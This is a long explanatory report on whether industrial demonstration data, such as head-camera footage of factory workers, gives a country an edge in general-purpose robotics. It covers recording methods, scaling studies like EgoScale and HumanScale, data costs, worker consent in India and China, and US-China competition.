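# Industrial demonstration data as a strategic resource in the robotics race

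## What is industrial demonstration data, and why might it decide a robotics race?

Industrial demonstration data consists of recordings, called demonstrations, that a robot can learn from to do factory, warehouse and workshop tasks. A person may do the task by hand or steer a robot through it, either on a working production line or in a mock-up of one.

Factories have used robots for decades, but mostly as machines bolted to one spot that repeat one programmed movement. The general-purpose robots that companies in the United States and China now want to build would do many tasks and adapt when the parts or the line changed. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of mobile robots on a car assembly line that could build a sports car, then an SUV, then a light truck.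 Such a robot runs on a policy, a trained model that turns what the robot senses into its next movements. A policy learns from examples, and usable examples of manual work are scarce. According to the data-advantage argument, this scarcity means that a country with a large industrial workforce to record will lead in general-purpose robots even if its AI models trail the best.

### Why robots have no internet to learn from

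Robots have no public stock of training data comparable to the text available to language models. A language model learns by predicting how a passage continues, and engineers adjust its parameters to reduce the error in its predictions. Almost any text will do, and one passage yields many exercises because engineers can cut it off at many different points. Potter (2026) reports in *How to Train Your Robot* that OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), much of it scraped from the web, and that the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the world's stock of good, accessible text came to around 300 trillion tokens.

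Training data for robots is scarce even though the web holds an enormous amount of video of people working with their hands. A language model can learn from text because the text contains the words it has to predict, but a video of someone opening a drawer doesn't show how hard the person pulled or which motor commands would make a robot's arm do the same. *Physical AI* (2026), a long technical survey from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes observation as providing appearance and visible motion, but neither executable commands nor contact forces.

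So somebody has to make the data. The best-known pooled collection, Open X-Embodiment, holds more than a million trajectories (recorded runs of a task) from 22 kinds of robot, but that count overstates its usefulness. The contributing laboratories used different reference points, and some recorded movement as absolute positions while others recorded velocities, so the same seven numbers can produce different motions on different machines.

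Estimates of how much more data the industry needs vary widely. Jeff Xiong's essay *Data Hunger* gives a conservative figure of 1.2 million hours of high-quality data and a second figure of tens of millions of hours for a truly capable model. It puts worldwide output at 250,000 to 300,000 hours a month. At that pace, the industry could record 1.2 million hours in under half a year, but tens of millions would take several years, or longer if much of the output turns out to be unusable.

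### Learning by imitation

The standard way to use a demonstration is imitation learning. Developers divide the recording into moments. For each moment, they give the model what the robot could sense, usually camera images and the positions of its own joints, and have it predict the next action, such as a set of joint angles. They compare the prediction with what the human expert did and adjust the model, much as they do when training on text. Potter calls this direct copying of an expert by its usual name, behavioural cloning.

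A recording is therefore useful to the extent that it shows both the situation and the action that followed. The recordings also need enough variety. An expert who folds aprons all day rarely drops one, so a policy trained only on expert work has no example of what to do after a drop. For this reason, the Shanghai team lists human takeovers, in which a person steers a robot back when it starts to go wrong, as a separate source of data. They also advise rotating the people who demonstrate, since a policy can learn one operator's habits along with the skill.

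### Four ways to make a demonstration

The main recording methods trade cost against closeness to the robot's own commands, and teleoperation is expensive but close. A person moves a pair of control arms, or wears a headset and an exoskeleton, and a robot follows along while a computer logs its joint positions, the commands, the camera images and the outcome. Since the data comes from the robot that will use it, it doesn't need to be translated. But every minute of recording ties up a robot and a person. An (2026), in *The Robotics Data Gap*, puts the cost of a rig at $50,000 to $150,000 and the yield at fewer than 200 demonstrations per worker per day. Teleoperation also tends to leave out touch. The operator often can't feel the object through the controls, so movements are clumsy, and as Potter understands it only a fraction of the recordings are useful for training. DROID, a well-known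 public collection that several sites gathered with the same robot arm, has 76,000 trajectories but only 350 hours of data, or about 17 seconds per trajectory.

A handheld gripper lets people record demonstrations without a robot. In the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), from Stanford, a person does the task with a copy of a robot's two-fingered gripper that has a camera at the wrist. The device logs the gripper's path and how far it opens. Xiong puts the cost of assembling one at roughly $500, and people can take it into kitchens, shops or workshops. FastUMI-100K, a public dataset of this type, has more than 100,000 trajectories across 54 household tasks. But the recordings don't account for the robot's arm, and a person can easily reach a spot at an angle that the arm can't, so developers have to filter and correct the paths afterwards. The device also doesn't capture finger movements,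 so a worker can't use it to demonstrate separating two sheets of fabric by rubbing them.

Motion-capture gloves fill that gap. Sensors in the glove track each finger's joints while a tracker on the wrist follows the hand through space, which makes gloves the natural choice for robots with human-like hands. They record the hand's shape very well, but measuring how hard the fingers press requires separate touch sensors. The recordings also reflect the reach and proportions of a human hand, which can differ from the robot's.

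Egocentric video, recorded by a camera worn on the head or body, is the cheapest kind. The worker does the job almost as usual, and recording can go on for a whole shift. Ego4D, a public collection of video of daily activities, has 3,670 hours from 74 locations in nine countries. The camera captures what the worker saw and did in natural surroundings, and almost nothing else. An objects that a phone on someone's forehead records what a fold looks like but doesn't show whether the grip is secure or slipping. The Shanghai team rates egocentric and public video low on executability, portable devices medium, and teleoperation high. The team warns that hand positions recovered from video are only stand-ins for robot actions and shouldn't be labeled as real ones.

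### From one recording to a skill

Suppose a worker in a garment factory wears a small camera on her headband while she folds aprons, slides them into plastic bags and packs the bags into cartons. The developer receives ordinary colour video, which a robot cannot copy directly because the file contains images but no movement data. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Nvidia and two American universities, explains in detail how to turn such video into a working robot skill. The team used 20,854 hours of it.

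They first work out how the camera moved, because when the worker glances from the stack of aprons to the carton, her hands slide across the picture even if she holds them still. Mapping software uses the shifting background to calculate the camera's position and direction in every frame. A second program then estimates the pose of her hand relative to the camera, as 21 points from the wrist to the fingertips. Both programs are off-the-shelf, and both make mistakes on footage this messy.

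The next step puts the two together. Write T for the camera's pose in the room at time t (its position and orientation, packed into one matrix) and H for the wrist's pose as the camera saw it. Then the wrist's pose in the room is

W(t) = T(t) · H(t)

and its movement since the start of the clip is

ΔW(t) = W(0)⁻¹ · W(t)

The clip here is the short stretch of movement that the model must predict in one go. The second formula expresses each later pose relative to the first, which removes the worker's position in the factory and her head movements. The result describes a movement such as "forward a forearm's length, down a little, palm turned inward", and a robot's arm can take commands in the same form.

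Finger movements are harder to transfer because the person in the recording and the robot differ in body, reach, hands and sensors, which roboticists call the embodiment gap. Zheng and colleagues chose a robot hand with 22 independently controlled joint movements. For every frame, an optimization program searches for the joint angles that best reproduce the worker's hand without bending any joint past its limit. They also tried two simpler versions. Using only the wrist produced policies that gripped tools too weakly or closed the hand too soon. Tracking the fingertips as points in space worked on some tasks, but small errors in those points produced nonsensical joint positions, and the robot lost its grip.

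The apron clip is now a series of images with arm and finger movements attached, and it can join the rest of the data for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large, mixed dataset. The team's 20,854 hours of footage covered 6,015 tasks and 43,237 kinds of object, and they added 829 hours of more precisely tracked tabletop work. Shops, clothing businesses, repair services and food businesses supplied more than half of the footage, and factories were among the many settings that contributed small amounts. The team trained a vision-language-action model (VLA), which they built by extending a model of images and text, called the backbone, to output movements. Given a picture and an instruction such as "put the apron in the bag", the VLA predicts the next short run of movement. Pretraining used 256 Nvidia GB200 processors.

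After this stage, the model can predict quite well what a pair of human hands will do next, but it has never moved a robot. The team then adapted it using a small set of matched human and robot data. People performed each of 344 tabletop tasks about 30 times, wearing gloves and wrist trackers, in front of the same cameras as the robot, set at the same angles. Operators then teleoperated the robot through each task about five times. This produced roughly 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data. While training on this data, the team froze the backbone and updated only the parts that process images and produce movement, so that the model adapted to the robot's cameras and joints without losing its ability to understand instructions.

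In the last stage, post-training, the model adapts to one job using demonstrations of that job. For the aprons, an operator would steer the robot through the packing task perhaps 100 times. Zheng and colleagues used 100 demonstrations for most of their test tasks, including sorting cards and drawing liquid into a syringe, and 20 for rolling up a shirt. They also tried teaching a robot to fold a shirt with only one robot demonstration and 100 matched human ones. The policy that had both pretraining and the matched data succeeded 88% of the time, while policies missing either one failed.

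The apron worker's clip helps teach the robot how hands handle things in general, rather than how to pack aprons. The robot can then learn any particular job from far fewer robot demonstrations. Before post-training, the recipe uses more than 5,000 hours of human video for every hour of robot recording, and the robots did better the more human video the team used. Results like this make a large workforce look like a strategic asset.

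### The argument in five links

To get from a recipe like this one to a national lead in robotics, five things have to be true.

1. More demonstrations make better robots. If improvement stopped after a modest number of hours, a small country could record all it needed.
2. Factory recordings teach skills that carry over to other tasks, other workplaces and robots with bodies unlike the worker's. Otherwise a million hours of apron packing buys a good apron packer.
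3. Nothing cheaper replaces them. Simulation, internet video and robots practising on their own are the obvious candidates.
4. Borrowed models suffice. A robot maker with no frontier model of its own (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day) can build on somebody else's, most easily an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download.
5. The holder can keep rivals from the data. Recordings that everybody can buy or copy improve everybody's robots.

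The people who make the argument lean on different links, and they don't all have the same kind of recording in mind.

Xiong makes the data-advantage argument most boldly. Companies can buy processors and hire talent, he reasons, but somebody has to produce data, and so "manufacturing scale itself becomes a data-generating infrastructure". He sees China betting on factories and training fields, and the United States on GPU clusters (warehouses of AI processors) and foundation models. He builds on the CSET report, in which Hannas and colleagues focus mainly on artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. They find that many Chinese scientists expect to reach it through robots and other machines that act in the world. Their report supports the data-advantage argument by describing factory robots that would collect data on everything they touch, share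 it with one another and improve as they work. A country with more robots in more places could presumably run this "virtuous cycle" faster.

Beniamino Irdi's *The AI Race Enters the Physical World* (2026), written for the German Marshall Fund, describes two paths for AI. The first is developing ever-larger language models, where the United States leads, with $285.9 billion in private AI funding in 2025 against China's $12.4 billion. The second is developing systems that sense and act in the physical world, where Irdi judges China ahead in "building the substrate". This is a claim about foundations and is milder than Xiong's. Irdi expects the advantage to go to whichever side can combine the two paths and deploy the result at scale.

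*Embodied AI* (Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, comes closest to the workforce version of the argument but also reports its most awkward difficulty. As the largest manufacturer, China has many real situations that "generate rich datasets critical for training embodied AI systems". Yet Chinese developers often struggle to get this data, and some industry leaders have asked the government to open up what its agencies and state-owned companies hold. A factory's recordings belong to the factory, so a nearby robot start-up may be no better able to use them than one in California.

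An's essay makes the fullest case for the third and fifth links. The newsletter of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington policy group, published it as his own view, not SCSP's. An runs a company that builds data infrastructure for robotics, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion. He argues that synthetic data, which computers generate by varying real recordings, "amplifies a real corpus; it cannot originate one". He compares teleoperation facilities to the chip plants of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, whose output the rest of the industry can't do without, and expects the facilities' accumulated data to give early movers a lead that latecomers find increasingly hard to match.

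But An thinks the scarce resource is teleoperation recorded with a full set of sensors in purpose-built centres, of which China has more than 40 with government backing. He says state coordination, "not the scale of labor", sets China apart. If he is right about which recordings matter, a country needs rigs and money more than it needs millions of factory workers. EgoScale is evidence against this, since most of its data was head-camera video of people doing ordinary work. An also thinks that no single country, not even China, can gather all the variety of data that robots will need, and he proposes agreements for sharing it across borders.

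Other sources each support a single link in the argument. An analysis from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) says that the next model improves as robots do more tasks in messy real settings, and contrasts this with AI that learns from scraped text. *China Just Made Physical AI the Center of Its Economy*, a newsletter piece from Six Degrees of Robotics, reports that roughly 2,027,000 industrial robots were working in China's factories by 2024, about 4.5 times Japan's number. It treats the country's training centres as an industrial policy to turn an accidental data advantage into a "moat". Greeven (2026) states the fourth link most plainly in *‘China shock 3.0’ is coming. And it’ll be AI-powered robots*. He says China is ahead in manufacturing, has more room than any other country to train robots, and has the top open-source AI models, so its robot makers could borrow models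 developed in China. At least one already has. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer describe humanoid robots from the Chinese maker UBTech working in a Zeekr car factory in March 2025 on a model built from DeepSeek R1, which is open-weight.

Some of the strongest endorsements come from American executives. The Star's *A Chinese robotics start-up beat Nvidia on a global AI ranking* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that for robots "data is the hardest problem". It also quotes Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI and has since joined Meta, calling China "fundamentally very well positioned on data". Wang added that many US companies rely on Chinese data to train their robot models, which could mean that they are dependent on China or that the data is already for sale.

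### The case for models, computing power and simulation

Potter traces the opposite emphasis to the scaling hypothesis, set out by the essayist Gwern in 2020, which holds that AI progress comes from increasing model size, data and computing power together. On this view, data is one of three ingredients, and American firms are strongest in the other two. Hannas and colleagues find that many AI scientists and large companies in the United States and Europe still regard language models, including versions that handle images and sound, as the most promising route to general intelligence. If they are right, a robot would get most of its ability from a model trained on other kinds of data.

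The Chinese writers Zhong Dingjing and Sun Li describe the same split in a management-journal article that the news site Huxiu republished as *物理AI重塑中国制造的全球竞争力* (2026) ("Physical AI reshapes the global competitiveness of Chinese manufacturing"). They call the American approach model-driven, relying on closed systems and high-end computing, and the Chinese approach scenario-driven, relying on open collaboration and many places to try things out. They think the scenario-driven approach suits China, partly because the country installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

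The more pointed version of the argument concerns what Chinese robot makers still have to get from abroad. *Embodied Intelligence* (2026), by the Berlin institute MERICS, describes January's Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas, where more than half of the exhibitors in the humanoid section were Chinese, while Nvidia presented the foundation models that control robots and the simulation platforms for training them. In that division of labour, China builds the robots and an American company supplies the software. MERICS attributes China's robot expansion partly to its car and electronics industries, whose technology is easy to adapt for robots, and also to a growing labour shortage, rising labour costs and ambitious state policies. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer count limited access to advanced AI chips, for both training and running models, among China's main weaknesses. They add that China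 still imports much of its supply of high-precision force and torque sensors, which matter for demonstration recordings because they measure what a camera can't see.

Chinese firms seem to recognize the importance of this data. The Business Times' *China's robot makers have mastered the moves* (2026) reports that by November 2026 these firms were racing to build AI "brains" for robots that could already move well, and were training those brains on both real-world data and simulations.

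## Who is recording factory workers, and is a large workforce needed?

Data companies are putting head cameras on factory workers in India, Southeast Asia and China, and robot developers, many of them American, are buying the video. The amounts gathered so far don't require a large workforce. The 20,854 hours of video used for EgoScale equal one week's work by about 520 people, the workforce of a single mid-sized factory.

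### Inside the factories

In NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (October 2026), Diaa Hadid meets a real counterpart to the apron worker in the earlier example. Shoba Kirubakaran, 40, packs aprons at the Texworth textile factory in Karur, southern India. She said it was the third time the company had told her to wear a GoPro. Nobody there had explained that the video would train robots to do her job, and she learned this from NPR. She earns $90 a month for working six days a week from around nine to six, or about 40 cents an hour.

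The recordings go to Objectways, a data company with offices in India and the United States, which sells them to AI developers. AFP reporters saw eight people wearing its cameras and smart glasses at a textile factory in Karur (Dawn, *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich*, 2026). DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) reports that thousands of factory workers across the country wear body-mounted cameras.

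The best-documented case is a trial near Delhi in March and April 2026. Egolab.AI, a start-up founded by two Indian teenagers that January, sent teams with head cameras to two unconnected garment companies, Pearl Global and Pearl Apparel. Scroll's *How big tech is harnessing the data of Indian factory workers* reports that the teams told Pearl Global's workers they wanted to see what people did during their shifts. Workers there said nobody had obtained their spoken or written consent. Egolab's head of business operations told Scroll that the company had obtained consent "in our own way", but didn't explain what that meant.

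An openDemocracy reporter interviewed 20 workers from the two companies for The India Forum's *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (2026). Staff at Pearl Apparel had told tailors that the cameras would impress clients and lead to pay rises. The tailors suspected the cameras were for AI, so a few prised them open, put the memory cards in their phones and found three-minute clips of their hands and voices. Their payment was a carton of mango drink. Many complained of heat and headaches, and they began removing the cameras or wearing them only some of the time to spoil the footage. A manager at Pearl Apparel said that no worker kept the camera on for all eight hours. The trial ended after two weeks, shortly after local strikes over pay.

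The factories had their own reasons to take part. Egolab offered them a free "labour efficiency report" based on the same video. Its sample report listed workers as idle for 2.2 hours a day and singled out one camera whose wearer attracted colleagues from other stations. Other factories received payment while workers reported receiving nothing extra, according to GoodElectronics' *Indian factory workers raise concerns over AI data collection and automation*, which summarizes a Guardian investigation of June 2026. The owners whom Arab News contacted for *Viral video sparks worry over Indian workers training their own replacements* denied filming anyone.

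Data companies seem to give a better deal to people they recruit individually. Newslaundry's *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (2026) describes stallholders who knew their footage would train robots and had agreed to wear a headband for pay. Sushmitha, a tailor with her own shop, said the company had told her a robot might one day take over her work. She could refuse, which Kirubakaran probably couldn't do.

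Two data vendors in China's Guangdong province told Rest of World that they were working with dozens of electronics and packaging factories, where workers wear head cameras and wrist sensors. Some owners hesitate because they expect the equipment to slow the line. One vendor, Carson Lin, pays factories for the data and tells them that the trained robots will one day work in their factories.

JD.com, an online retailer with its own delivery network, has the largest plan. Yicai (2026) reported in March that the company wanted 5 million hours of video within a year and more than 10 million within two, from over 100,000 employees and up to 500,000 outsiders, plus a million hours of recordings from robots. According to Gasgoo's *JD.com Aggressively Bets on Embodied Intelligence*, the plan covers more than 100 settings, including factories, warehouses, homes, shops and hospitals, so only some of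 the data would be industrial. If 600,000 people took part, each would have to record about eight hours to meet the first year's target.

Robot makers also make their own recordings. Tesla, which is developing a humanoid robot, has hired workers to do tasks in motion-capture suits, according to *The Data Pyramid in Robotics* (2026), an essay from the venture-capital firm Wing. Wing expects that robots doing paid work in customers' plants will eventually supply the most valuable recordings, with people taking over when a robot gets stuck. But few such robots exist outside self-driving cars and tightly structured sites, and one that does a narrow job in a single plant may record little that helps elsewhere.

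### Build AI's factory datasets

The largest public collections of factory footage come from Build AI, a company that Edward Xu and Jonathan Jia registered in September 2025. It makes its own head cameras, and it bought Egolab in March 2026. Its first release, *Egocentric-10K*, came out in November 2025 and contains 10,000 hours of video from 85 factories. Workers contributed an average of 4.68 hours each, which implies about 2,100 workers, or 25 per factory. Voxel51's *Dataset Card for Egocentric 10K*, which documents a sample from one of the factories, says that the workers wore the cameras during normal operations.

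Build AI's *Egocentric-100K* followed in December, with 100,405 hours of video at an average of 7.06 hours per worker. Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanScale*, a study that compares human video with robot data, put the number of workers at 14,228. They point out that this release is several times larger than all the public teleoperation data they could count, about 20,000 hours. *Egocentric-100K* has a lower resolution than the first collection, at 456 by 256 pixels rather than 1,920 by 1,080, and takes up about a quarter of a gigabyte an hour rather than 1.6 gigabytes. The lower resolution presumably makes fingers harder to track.

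Neither collection includes sound, force readings or measured hand positions. Developers get video, the camera's optical settings and labels for the factory and worker, so they have to reconstruct the movements much as the EgoScale team did.

The third release, Egocentric-1M, came out in April 2026 with roughly a million hours, according to *10 Egocentric Datasets Reshaping Robotics and AI in 2026*, a blog post by the data-labelling company Labellerr. Build AI's releases grew from 10,000 hours to roughly a million in about five months. At seven hours each, a million hours would mean recording more than 140,000 workers.

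All three releases carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use them commercially. For the first two, Build AI asks only that users log in and share their contact details. According to Labellerr, the 100,000-hour set comes from Southeast Asia. A robot company in China or Germany can therefore train on those workers' movements without recording any workers itself.

### Who buys the footage, and what does an hour cost?

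Several sellers mention robot developers as customers but give little detail. In its documents, Egolab claims Tesla, Boston Dynamics (which the South Korean carmaker Hyundai controls) and Figure AI as customers. Objectways says it serves Fortune 500 companies, and most of its clients for first-person recordings of housework are in the United States. Its Indian clients want robots for work they can't find people to do, such as tapping rubber trees or dusting solar panels in remote places. MIT Technology Review reported that Micro1, a Palo Alto company, has hired thousands of contract workers in more than 50 countries to film themselves and sells the recordings to robotics companies. Wing says many robotics labs bought more head-camera video over the year to July 2026.

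Prices for the finished data are hard to find. Scroll reports the most useful figure, an estimate that robotics labs will spend $1.5 billion to $50 billion over two to three years on 100 million to 1 billion hours of data. If the low spending figure goes with the low number of hours, and the high with the high, that is $15 to $50 an hour.

The people who make the recordings get much less. In June 2026, a woman in Chennai earned 250 rupees (a little over $2) from Objectways for each hour of housework she filmed. The Bengaluru stallholders got 300 rupees an hour from Instawork, a San Francisco company. A mother in China's Shandong province made 20 yuan (about $3). *Ordinary Folk in China Are Helping to Train Robots* (Hu, 2026) describes home-based recorders earning 3,000 to 4,000 yuan a month ($442 to $590) and one full-time recorder, a former delivery rider, earning 6,000 to 7,000. The rest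 of the price presumably pays for equipment, checking, labelling and profit.

Wing estimated in July 2026 that teleoperation still costs over $100 an hour. Robotics Center's *How Much Does Robot Data Collection Cost in 2026?*, a vendor's guide, puts labour alone at $800 to $1,200 for 500 usable demonstrations. A teleoperation rig also costs far more than a camera. Ma and colleagues cite a cheap rig at about $20,000, and *AoE* (2026), a paper on collecting head-camera video, puts headsets or motion-capture gloves at over $2,000 per person.

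At $15 to $50 an hour, footage on the scale of EgoScale would cost $0.3 million to $1 million, and a million hours would cost $15 million to $50 million. A well-funded start-up could pay that, so at today's scale a country without cheap labour can buy footage instead of recording it.

### How many workers would it take?

A workforce of 25,000 could record a million hours in one 40-hour week. Pearl Global alone has more than 30,000 employees across five countries. The 14,228 workers in Egocentric-100K recorded an average of only seven hours each. If they had all worn the cameras for a 40-hour week, they would have produced about 570,000 hours.

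Those figures are based on every hour being usable, but some footage is not. Hands leave the picture, people wait for parts or chat, and the same movement repeats hundreds of times. Objectways' recording app sounds an alarm when the wearer's hands are out of view. Developers then filter the footage, remove duplicates and check it for privacy, and the share they discard varies widely between projects. Reka, an AI company, paid people to film their household routines and released 10,865 raw hours, of which 10,200 made it into the processed version. Open-HumanWAM, a project that trains robot models on human video, kept 50,000 of about 104,000 hours. EgoStudy kept under 2,000 of about 18,000. Differences in how strictly projects filter must explain part of this variation. Paid participants who know what has to be in the picture also probably record less unusable footage than tailors who have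 been looking for ways to take the camera off.

The table shows how many people would have to record full-time for a year, at 2,000 hours each, if developers kept half of the footage or a tenth of it.

| Usable hours | Comparable to | People needed if half is kept | People needed if a tenth is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,854 | EgoScale | 21 | 104 |
| 1 million | Egocentric-1M before filtering | 1,000 | 5,000 |
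| 10 million | JD.com's two-year target | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| 100 million | Low end of the labs' expected purchases | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| 1 billion | High end of the labs' expected purchases | 1 million | 5 million |

National workforces are much larger than most of these numbers. In the first half of the 2020s, manufacturing employed roughly 13 million people in the United States, 12 million in Vietnam, between 5 and 8 million in Germany, and somewhat over 100 million in China. Official counts differ in what they include. The American figure counts payroll jobs, and the lower German one leaves out firms with fewer than 50 employees. China's figure covers people at registered companies and misses many of the self-employed. Vietnam's comes from household surveys and includes people in family workshops.

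The number of factory workers in India depends on the definition. Registered factories employ just under 20 million people, and surveys that also count home workshops find about three times as many. Scroll reports that textiles alone directly employ nearly 45 million people, many of them in villages. A data company can reach registered factories far more easily than villages, so the smaller count is the better guide to how many workers could be recorded soon.

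Only the bottom row of the table comes near any of these totals. Five million full-time recorders would roughly equal the workforce of Germany's larger industrial firms, more than a third of American manufacturing workers, or about 5% of China's. Spreading the recording over three years would cut the number of recorders needed to a third.

No country will put a camera on every factory worker, though. If one in a hundred wore a camera all year, the United States would have 130,000 people recording. They would produce 130 million usable hours a year if developers kept half of the footage, or 26 million if they kept a tenth. China would get at least 1 billion or 200 million hours at the same rates. A developer who recorded only in the United States would therefore start to run short of workers somewhere between tens of millions and a little over 100 million usable hours a year. EgoScale used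 about 20,000 hours in total.

### What runs short before workers do

The first constraint is permission to record. Egolab said it aimed to collect 100 million hours, one from each of 100 million factory workers. It says it recruits 100 to 1,000 volunteers per factory, so it would need permission from the owners of at least 100,000 factories. Egocentric-10K averaged about 118 hours per factory, and at that rate a million hours would take some 8,500 factories. Each owner may worry about output or trade secrets, and workers can make the footage useless without openly refusing. Laws on worker consent and on sending recordings abroad may pose separate obstacles.

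Recording factory workers might be harder in a country with strong unions and privacy rules than it has been in India, and easier where the government can pressure employers. That would favour China over Germany for reasons that have little to do with the size of their workforces. But paying informed volunteers two or three dollars an hour avoids much of the problem.

Money is the next constraint, at least for the largest datasets. If developers kept only a tenth of what they bought, they would need to buy 10 billion raw hours to get a billion usable ones. At $15 to $50 an hour, that would cost $150 billion to $500 billion, which is comparable to all private AI investment in the United States in 2025. Buyers at that volume would demand lower prices, and sellers would learn to produce less unusable data. Even so, the cost would become prohibitive while 95% of China's factory workers were still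 available.

Of the limits on collecting this data, the need for variety most favours a big manufacturing country. A small team can record many hours. Rani N., a 21-year-old engineering graduate at Objectways' studio in Karur, records around 90 four-minute videos a day, or about six hours of footage. Fourteen people working at her pace for 250 days would match EgoScale's total hours. But EgoScale covered thousands of different tasks, while she mostly folds towels in a fake apartment, and her employer changes the wallpaper every few thousand hours to make the rooms look different.

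Ma and colleagues argue that the value of each extra hour of recording depends on whether it shows a model new movements, objects and surroundings. On that view, 40 hours from one apron packer are worth much less than an hour each from 40 people in different jobs, and the short average recording in Build AI's datasets is a strength. The number of distinct jobs and workplaces in a country also matters more than the number of workers. China's range of industries gives it many of these jobs and workplaces, but a smaller country with varied industry could still do well if it recorded some of each kind of work.

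Varied footage can also come from outside factories. For *HumanNet*, Deng and Zhou (2026) assembled a million hours of video of people handling objects and using tools. According to Ma and colleagues, the video was curated from the web and over 800,000 of the hours are first-person. Objectways pays Americans to film their housework because a robot that learns on steel plates in India may grip a ceramic one too hard and smash it. Where local detail matters, companies can pay local people to film a limited amount of footage.

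India's case suggests that a large workforce is not enough to make a country strong in this field. India has a vast pool of workers and some of the lowest recording costs anywhere, yet much of the footage goes to developers abroad. Spandan Roy, a roboticist in Hyderabad, told Scroll that this was unsurprising because companies such as Nvidia and Google have the money, the processors and most of the research breakthroughs. Build AI collects its Indian data through a subsidiary in Bengaluru, but most of its founders live in San Francisco.

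China differs because it has the developers as well as the workers, so its companies can record at home. American companies mostly outsource recording to poorer countries because their labour costs are higher. Marco Wang, an analyst at the research firm Interact Analysis, told Rest of World that the United States leads in talent and model research and China in "hardware and the data ecosystem". Recording at home may give Chinese developers closer contact with the factories where their robots will work, and footage that fits those factories better. American developers can still hire recorders in India, Vietnam or Nigeria, and so far nothing suggests that they have run out of people willing to sell them footage.

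## How much do robots improve as demonstrations are added?

Robots keep getting better as developers add demonstrations, at least up to the 53,000 hours of head-camera video that researchers at JD.com have tried. But several teams have found that going from 10,000 hours to 20,000 helps only about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Their estimates of the gain from ten times more video range from about 3 points out of 100 to nearly 40.

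The data-advantage argument depends on how much robots improve with more demonstrations, as well as whether they improve. If each step up in performance takes twice as much footage as the last, a rival with half as much footage is only one step behind.

### Equal gains from each doubling

The name for this pattern is log-linear scaling. Let S be a robot's score on some test and D the number of hours of demonstrations in its pretraining data. Then

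S(D) = S₀ + g · log₂(D / D₀)

where S₀ is the score at a starting amount D₀, and g is the gain from each doubling. Starting from 1,000 hours, the first doubling takes 1,000 extra hours, the fourth takes 8,000 and the tenth takes 512,000. On a graph whose horizontal axis gives every doubling the same width, the scores form a straight line.

In EgoScale, the best-known example, Zheng and colleagues pretrained separate models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of human video. For this test they left out the matched human and robot data in their full recipe, so that only the amount of video varied. They then trained every model on the same robot demonstrations of five tasks, including sorting cards and unscrewing bottle caps. Average task completion rose from 0.30 at 1,000 hours to 0.71 at 20,000, or about 0.095 per doubling, with no sign of levelling off.

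The team gave partial credit, so a completion score of 0.71 doesn't mean that the robot succeeded 71% of the time. In the task of moving fruit with tongs, a robot earned 0.4 for picking up the tongs, even if it never touched the fruit. The tests were also fairly small, with roughly 100 trials for each data size. The team trained each model twice and usually ran ten trials per task for each version.

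The team also measured validation loss, the model's prediction error on recordings held back from training, by comparing the hand movements it predicted with the ones people made in 2,000 clips of human video. Models trained on only 1,000 or 2,000 hours of footage improved for a while and then stalled or got worse, a sign that they were memorizing their training examples. Models trained on 10,000 hours or more kept improving throughout training.

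Zheng and colleagues fit the best loss at each size with the formula

L = 0.024 − 0.003 · ln(D)

and report an almost perfect fit. They define D as the number of hours, but the formula can't be right in that unit. It reaches zero at about 3,000 hours and is negative at 20,000, whereas the loss is an average of squared errors and can't be negative. Rounding in the two printed numbers isn't enough to explain the problem. The formula does give sensible values if D is in thousands of hours. The loss then falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000, or about 0.002 per doubling.

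Even the corrected line has to bend eventually, because its formula reaches zero at about 3 million hours and the completion score would hit its maximum of 1 at around 170,000 hours. Zheng and colleagues don't extrapolate beyond the range they tested.

Language models follow a slightly different pattern, called a power law, in which each doubling of the data removes a fixed proportion of the remaining avoidable error. A power law flattens out gradually and never goes below zero. The two patterns are nearly impossible to tell apart over the range that EgoScale covers, where a power law drawn through the first and last points of the corrected formula stays within 3% of it. At 200,000 hours, however, the log-linear formula gives a loss of 0.008, while the power law gives about 0.0105.

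### Human video against robot recordings

EgoScale shows that more human video helps, but a developer with a fixed budget also needs to know whether an hour of human video is as useful as an hour of robot data. The most direct comparison is HumanScale, by Ma and colleagues. They used a world-action model (WAM), a policy that is built on a video-prediction model and learns to predict both what will happen and what to do. They pretrained one version on up to 5,000 hours of head-camera video and another on up to 5,000 hours of recordings from several kinds of robot. They then trained both versions on the same 1,500 teleoperated demonstrations of 15 tasks.

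The team measured validation loss on new robot recordings. On the 15 familiar tasks, the two versions had similar losses, 0.0067 for human video and 0.0071 for robot data. On 25 tasks that neither version had been trained on, the loss was about 20% lower for human video, at 0.0204 compared with 0.0254 for robot data. Adding robot data barely helped on these unfamiliar tasks, where the loss stayed near 0.025 at every dataset size, while adding human video steadily reduced it.

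The paper's summary reports larger gains for the model pretrained on human video: a 24% lower loss, and success rates 52.5% and 90% higher (in percentage points) on familiar and unfamiliar tests. These gains are over a model with no pretraining on either human video or robot data, although the summary reads as though the comparison is with robot data. In trials on a real two-armed robot, the model pretrained on human video succeeded 92.5% of the time with familiar objects and 90% with unfamiliar ones, against 40% and 0% for the model without pretraining. This shows that human video is far better than no pretraining. The team didn't run the robot-pretrained model in these trials, so the only evidence favoring human video over robot data is prediction error.

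HumanScale also shows that pretraining on the first 100 hours of human video reduced the loss on unfamiliar tasks slightly more than adding the next 4,900 hours did. The first 100 hours cut the loss to 0.0234, from about 0.027 without pretraining, a baseline implied by the paper's percentages. One person could record 100 hours in two and a half weeks, but that footage would be much less varied than the team's, which was chosen for variety.

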